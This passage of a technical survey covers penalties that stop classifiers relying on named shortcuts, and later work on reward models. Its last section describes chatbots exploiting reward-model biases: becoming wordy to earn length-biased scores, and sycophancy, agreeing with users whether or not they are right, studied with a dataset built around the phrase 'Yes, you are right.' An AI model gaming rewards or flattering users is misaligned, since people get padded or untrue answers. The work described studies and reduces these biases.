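### Small batches and rare groups

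Counting tends to overestimate leakage, because random variation in a small sample looks like dependence. Xu gives the leading term of this bias for hard counts:

$$\frac{K_Y\,(K_{\hat{Y}}-1)(K_Z-1)}{2n}\text{ nats}$$

Each $K$ is the number of values a variable can take, and $n$ is the number of examples. When all three variables are binary, the bias is $1/n$, so a model with no leakage appears to leak about 0.016 nats in a batch of 64. For groups of equal size, a real leakage of 0.016 nats is compatible with an 18-point gap in error rates. On a test set of 10,000 examples, the bias is only 0.0001 nats. Shuffling the shortcut values within each label and repeating the calculation shows how much of the apparent leakage comes from chance.

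The formula assumes that the batch contains enough of every combination, which often isn't true. Waterbirds on land are so rare in the Waterbirds training set that a random batch of 64 pictures contains none of them about 47 percent of the time. Every waterbird in such a batch has the same background, so the waterbird term of the penalty is zero however much the model relies on the background. With batches of 256, this happens about 5 percent of the time.

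Xu's hardest test was predicting which of 20 occupations a person has, with nine racial groups as the sensitive variable. That makes 180 combinations of label and group for 2,576 people. The hard-count formula gives a bias of 0.59 nats even for the full dataset, while Xu reports leakages below 0.01. Xu notes that the formula is only a rough guide here because averaged probabilities vary less than individual answers. Results were similar for batch sizes from 512 to 4,096, but five-fold cross-validation leaves only about 2,060 training examples, so the two largest batch sizes would contain nearly the same people.

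### What the counting penalties achieved

Xu found that adding the penalty directly to the classification loss produced models with little predictive information. Xu therefore divides each of the two terms by the size of its gradient, so that neither dominates, and varies the balance between them.

On CelebA, Xu used the fixed features of a pretrained ResNet-18 to predict whether a person was smiling. The table gives the best accuracy each approach reached while keeping the gap between the sexes within a limit. The gap is the average of the differences in false positive and false negative rates.

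| Type of answer | Largest gap allowed | Counting penalty | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, following the probabilities | 1 point | 54.5% | 50.4% |
| Random, following the probabilities | 2 points | 71.0% | 50.4% |
| Random, following the probabilities | 5 points | 77.4% | 76.2% |
| Thresholded | 1 point | 48.2% | 64.3% |
| Thresholded | 2 points | 48.2% | 66.4% |
| Thresholded | 5 points | 83.5% | 84.3% |

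The penalty controls random answers, and for these the method did best at every limit. For thresholded answers, it met the two stricter limits only with a model whose scores ranked people no better than chance. This is consistent with the waterbird example, where equal average probabilities led to unequal decisions.

On census data, the simpler remedy of withholding the person's sex from the network worked about as well as the penalty. A network trained without either had 79.0 percent accuracy and a gap of 3.6 points with thresholded answers. The best penalised network with a gap of at most 5 points had 79.1 percent accuracy and a gap of 3.1 points. For occupations, the penalised model was right 8.7 percent of the time with leakage below 0.005 nats, compared with 5 percent for guessing. An adversarial method did about as well as the penalty.

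Monnier and colleagues divided people in census data into eight groups by sex, race and relationship status. One experiment used a conditional penalty, $I(\hat{Y};Z|Y=1)$, which targets equal true positive rates. They needed a penalty weight of about 13 to bring every pair of groups within 20 points of each other, compared with about 0.16 for statistical parity. They attribute the difficulty to scarce data, because the conditional penalty uses only people with high incomes, about a quarter of the total. Results were weakest for non-white groups.

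In another run, they penalised only differences in overall accuracy between groups. Those differences disappeared, but some gaps in true positive rates grew. Their CelebA experiments penalised marginal leakage, so they don't test the conditional measure. When the model had to recognise three hair colours, the strongest penalty reduced marginal leakage by 96 percent and accuracy by 9.1 percent.

### Labels that are numbers

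All of these methods compare examples with the same label. If the label is a number, such as a person's age or the angle of an object, there may be no two examples with exactly the same value. One then has to compare examples with similar labels and decide how similar they need to be.

Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that this decision can't be avoided. For continuous variables, if a test raises a false alarm at most 5 percent of the time for every distribution in which two variables are independent given a third, then it also has at most a 5 percent chance of detecting any particular dependence. A useful test therefore has to assume something about the data, for example that the relationship changes smoothly with the label. This problem doesn't arise in the same way with a discrete label, because one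 can test for ordinary independence among examples that share a label.

Kavak and colleagues' method, DISCO, handles numerical labels with conditional distance correlation. The basic idea is to take pairs of examples and check whether those with very different shortcut values also tend to have very different predictions. The calculation combines three averages into $S_1+S_2-2S_3$:

- $S_1$ is the average product of the two distances, one between the predictions and one between the shortcut values, for the same pair of examples.
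- $S_2$ is the product of the average distances.
- $S_3$ is the average product when the two distances have only one example in common.

If a prediction copies an evenly split binary background, these averages are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the result is 0.25. If the prediction and background are independent, all three averages are 0.25 and the result is zero. To condition on the label, DISCO repeats the calculation around each label value, giving more weight to examples with nearby labels, and averages the results.

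In theory, dividing this quantity by a measure of spread turns it into a correlation between 0 and 1, but the estimator that Kavak and colleagues define leaves out the division. Halving the spread of all predictions therefore halves the penalty without making the predictions less dependent on the shortcut, although the ordinary loss discourages shrinking the spread this way.

In *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2022) use kernels, functions that measure the similarity of two data points. A kernel can represent a distribution as a single point in an abstract space. At each value of the conditioning variables, their measure is the distance between the point for the actual joint distribution and the point for the distribution that independence would produce. With common kernels such as the Gaussian, the measure is zero only under conditional independence.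 It works for numbers, categories and mixtures of the two, but it isn't in bits or nats, so one can't compare its values with those of Cobias.

Quinzan and colleagues warn that forcing their measure to zero usually ruins a model's predictions. They suggest training a model without the penalty first, deciding how much accuracy to give up, and then searching for the strongest penalty that stays within that limit. They also prove that, under extra assumptions about the causal graph, a suitable conditional independence implies a form of counterfactual invariance. Fawkes and Evans showed that without such assumptions, conditional independence provides little assurance of counterfactual invariance.

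Quinzan and colleagues' penalty made training between two and several hundred times slower, although approximations can reduce this. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) proposes a related kernel method, CIRCE, that needs a third as many regressions. Doubling the batch size multiplies DISCO's computation by eight, compared with four for the kernel methods. But DISCO has only one estimation setting to tune, while the others have three, so trying ten values of each takes ten runs instead of a thousand.

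Kavak and colleagues compared the three methods on tasks where they could remove the association from the test data. In one task, the model predicted the pose of a face, with lighting as the shortcut. In another, it predicted the vertical position of a shape, with horizontal position as the shortcut. The methods performed about equally well on both. In a third task, the model had to predict the rotation of a simulated 3D object without relying on its position, brightness or size. DISCO did slightly better than Quinzan and colleagues' measure, and CIRCE performed poorly. Kavak and colleagues could not reproduce the trend that CIRCE's developers had reported for the shapes, so CIRCE's results may partly reflect the training set-up.

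### Named shortcuts and language models

Every method above except label noise requires someone to name the shortcut and record its value for each training example. This is feasible for sex or background but harder for text, where a model could rely on length, tone, confidence or a turn of phrase. All the experiments described here with conditional mutual information penalties use images or tables of personal data. Work on language models has adopted some of these ideas, mostly with other measures.

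Much of it concerns reward models, which score a chatbot's responses. A reward model learns from pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one, and developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores. If people tended to choose longer responses, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the chatbot may become wordy.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to penalising conditional leakage. It groups responses by length and penalises differences between the groups' score distributions, using the maximum mean discrepancy that Veitch and colleagues used for BERT. One version compares all responses together, and the other compares chosen and rejected responses separately, so it conditions on the label, as separation does.

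Wang and colleagues built one dataset to study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. The phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the chosen response in 80 percent of pairs and the rejected one in the other 20 percent. The phrase and the human choice share 0.278 bits of mutual information, so a penalty on unconditional mutual information would count against even a reward model that always identified the better response. Wang and colleagues report that their approach reduces bias from length and sycophancy, among other sources.

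Other recent methods also target attributes chosen in advance. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) adds a sycophantic phrase to part of a preference dataset and tests whether a reward model still prefers correct answers to flattering wrong ones. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports a reward model whose average score for answers to math problems barely changes with length (the standard deviation across length groups is 0.03). *BiasReducer* (2026) edits a reward model without retraining it, using rewritten responses that differ in an attribute such as length.

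Sivakaran and Yang (2025) minimise a conditional mutual information while fine-tuning language models, in *Leveraging Conditional Mutual Information to Improve Large Language Model Fine-Tuning For Classification*. They aim to improve accuracy in general rather than to reduce reliance on a named shortcut, and their models were more accurate than BERT on six of eight language tasks.

Removing one named shortcut can strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a reward model for a single bias redirects training pressure towards other biases. It cites evidence that length and sycophancy are closely linked inside reward models, and that a chatbot trained to exploit only one also shows more of the other. It also notes that longer answers sometimes earn higher scores because they contain more information. A conditional penalty would allow for this as far as people's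 choices reflect it, but it would also fail to penalize a preference for length that the people themselves had.

Another approach changes how a trained model is used, without retraining it. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) use a second model to rewrite each input with a different value of the shortcut, then take a weighted average of the first model's predictions for the rewritten versions. They prove that the best shortcut-invariant predictor has this form. The right weights depend on the training data, so in general one can't work them out from the trained model and unlabelled test examples. Their method for choosing among several weightings performed nearly as well as models fine-tuned on data in which the shortcut was balanced.
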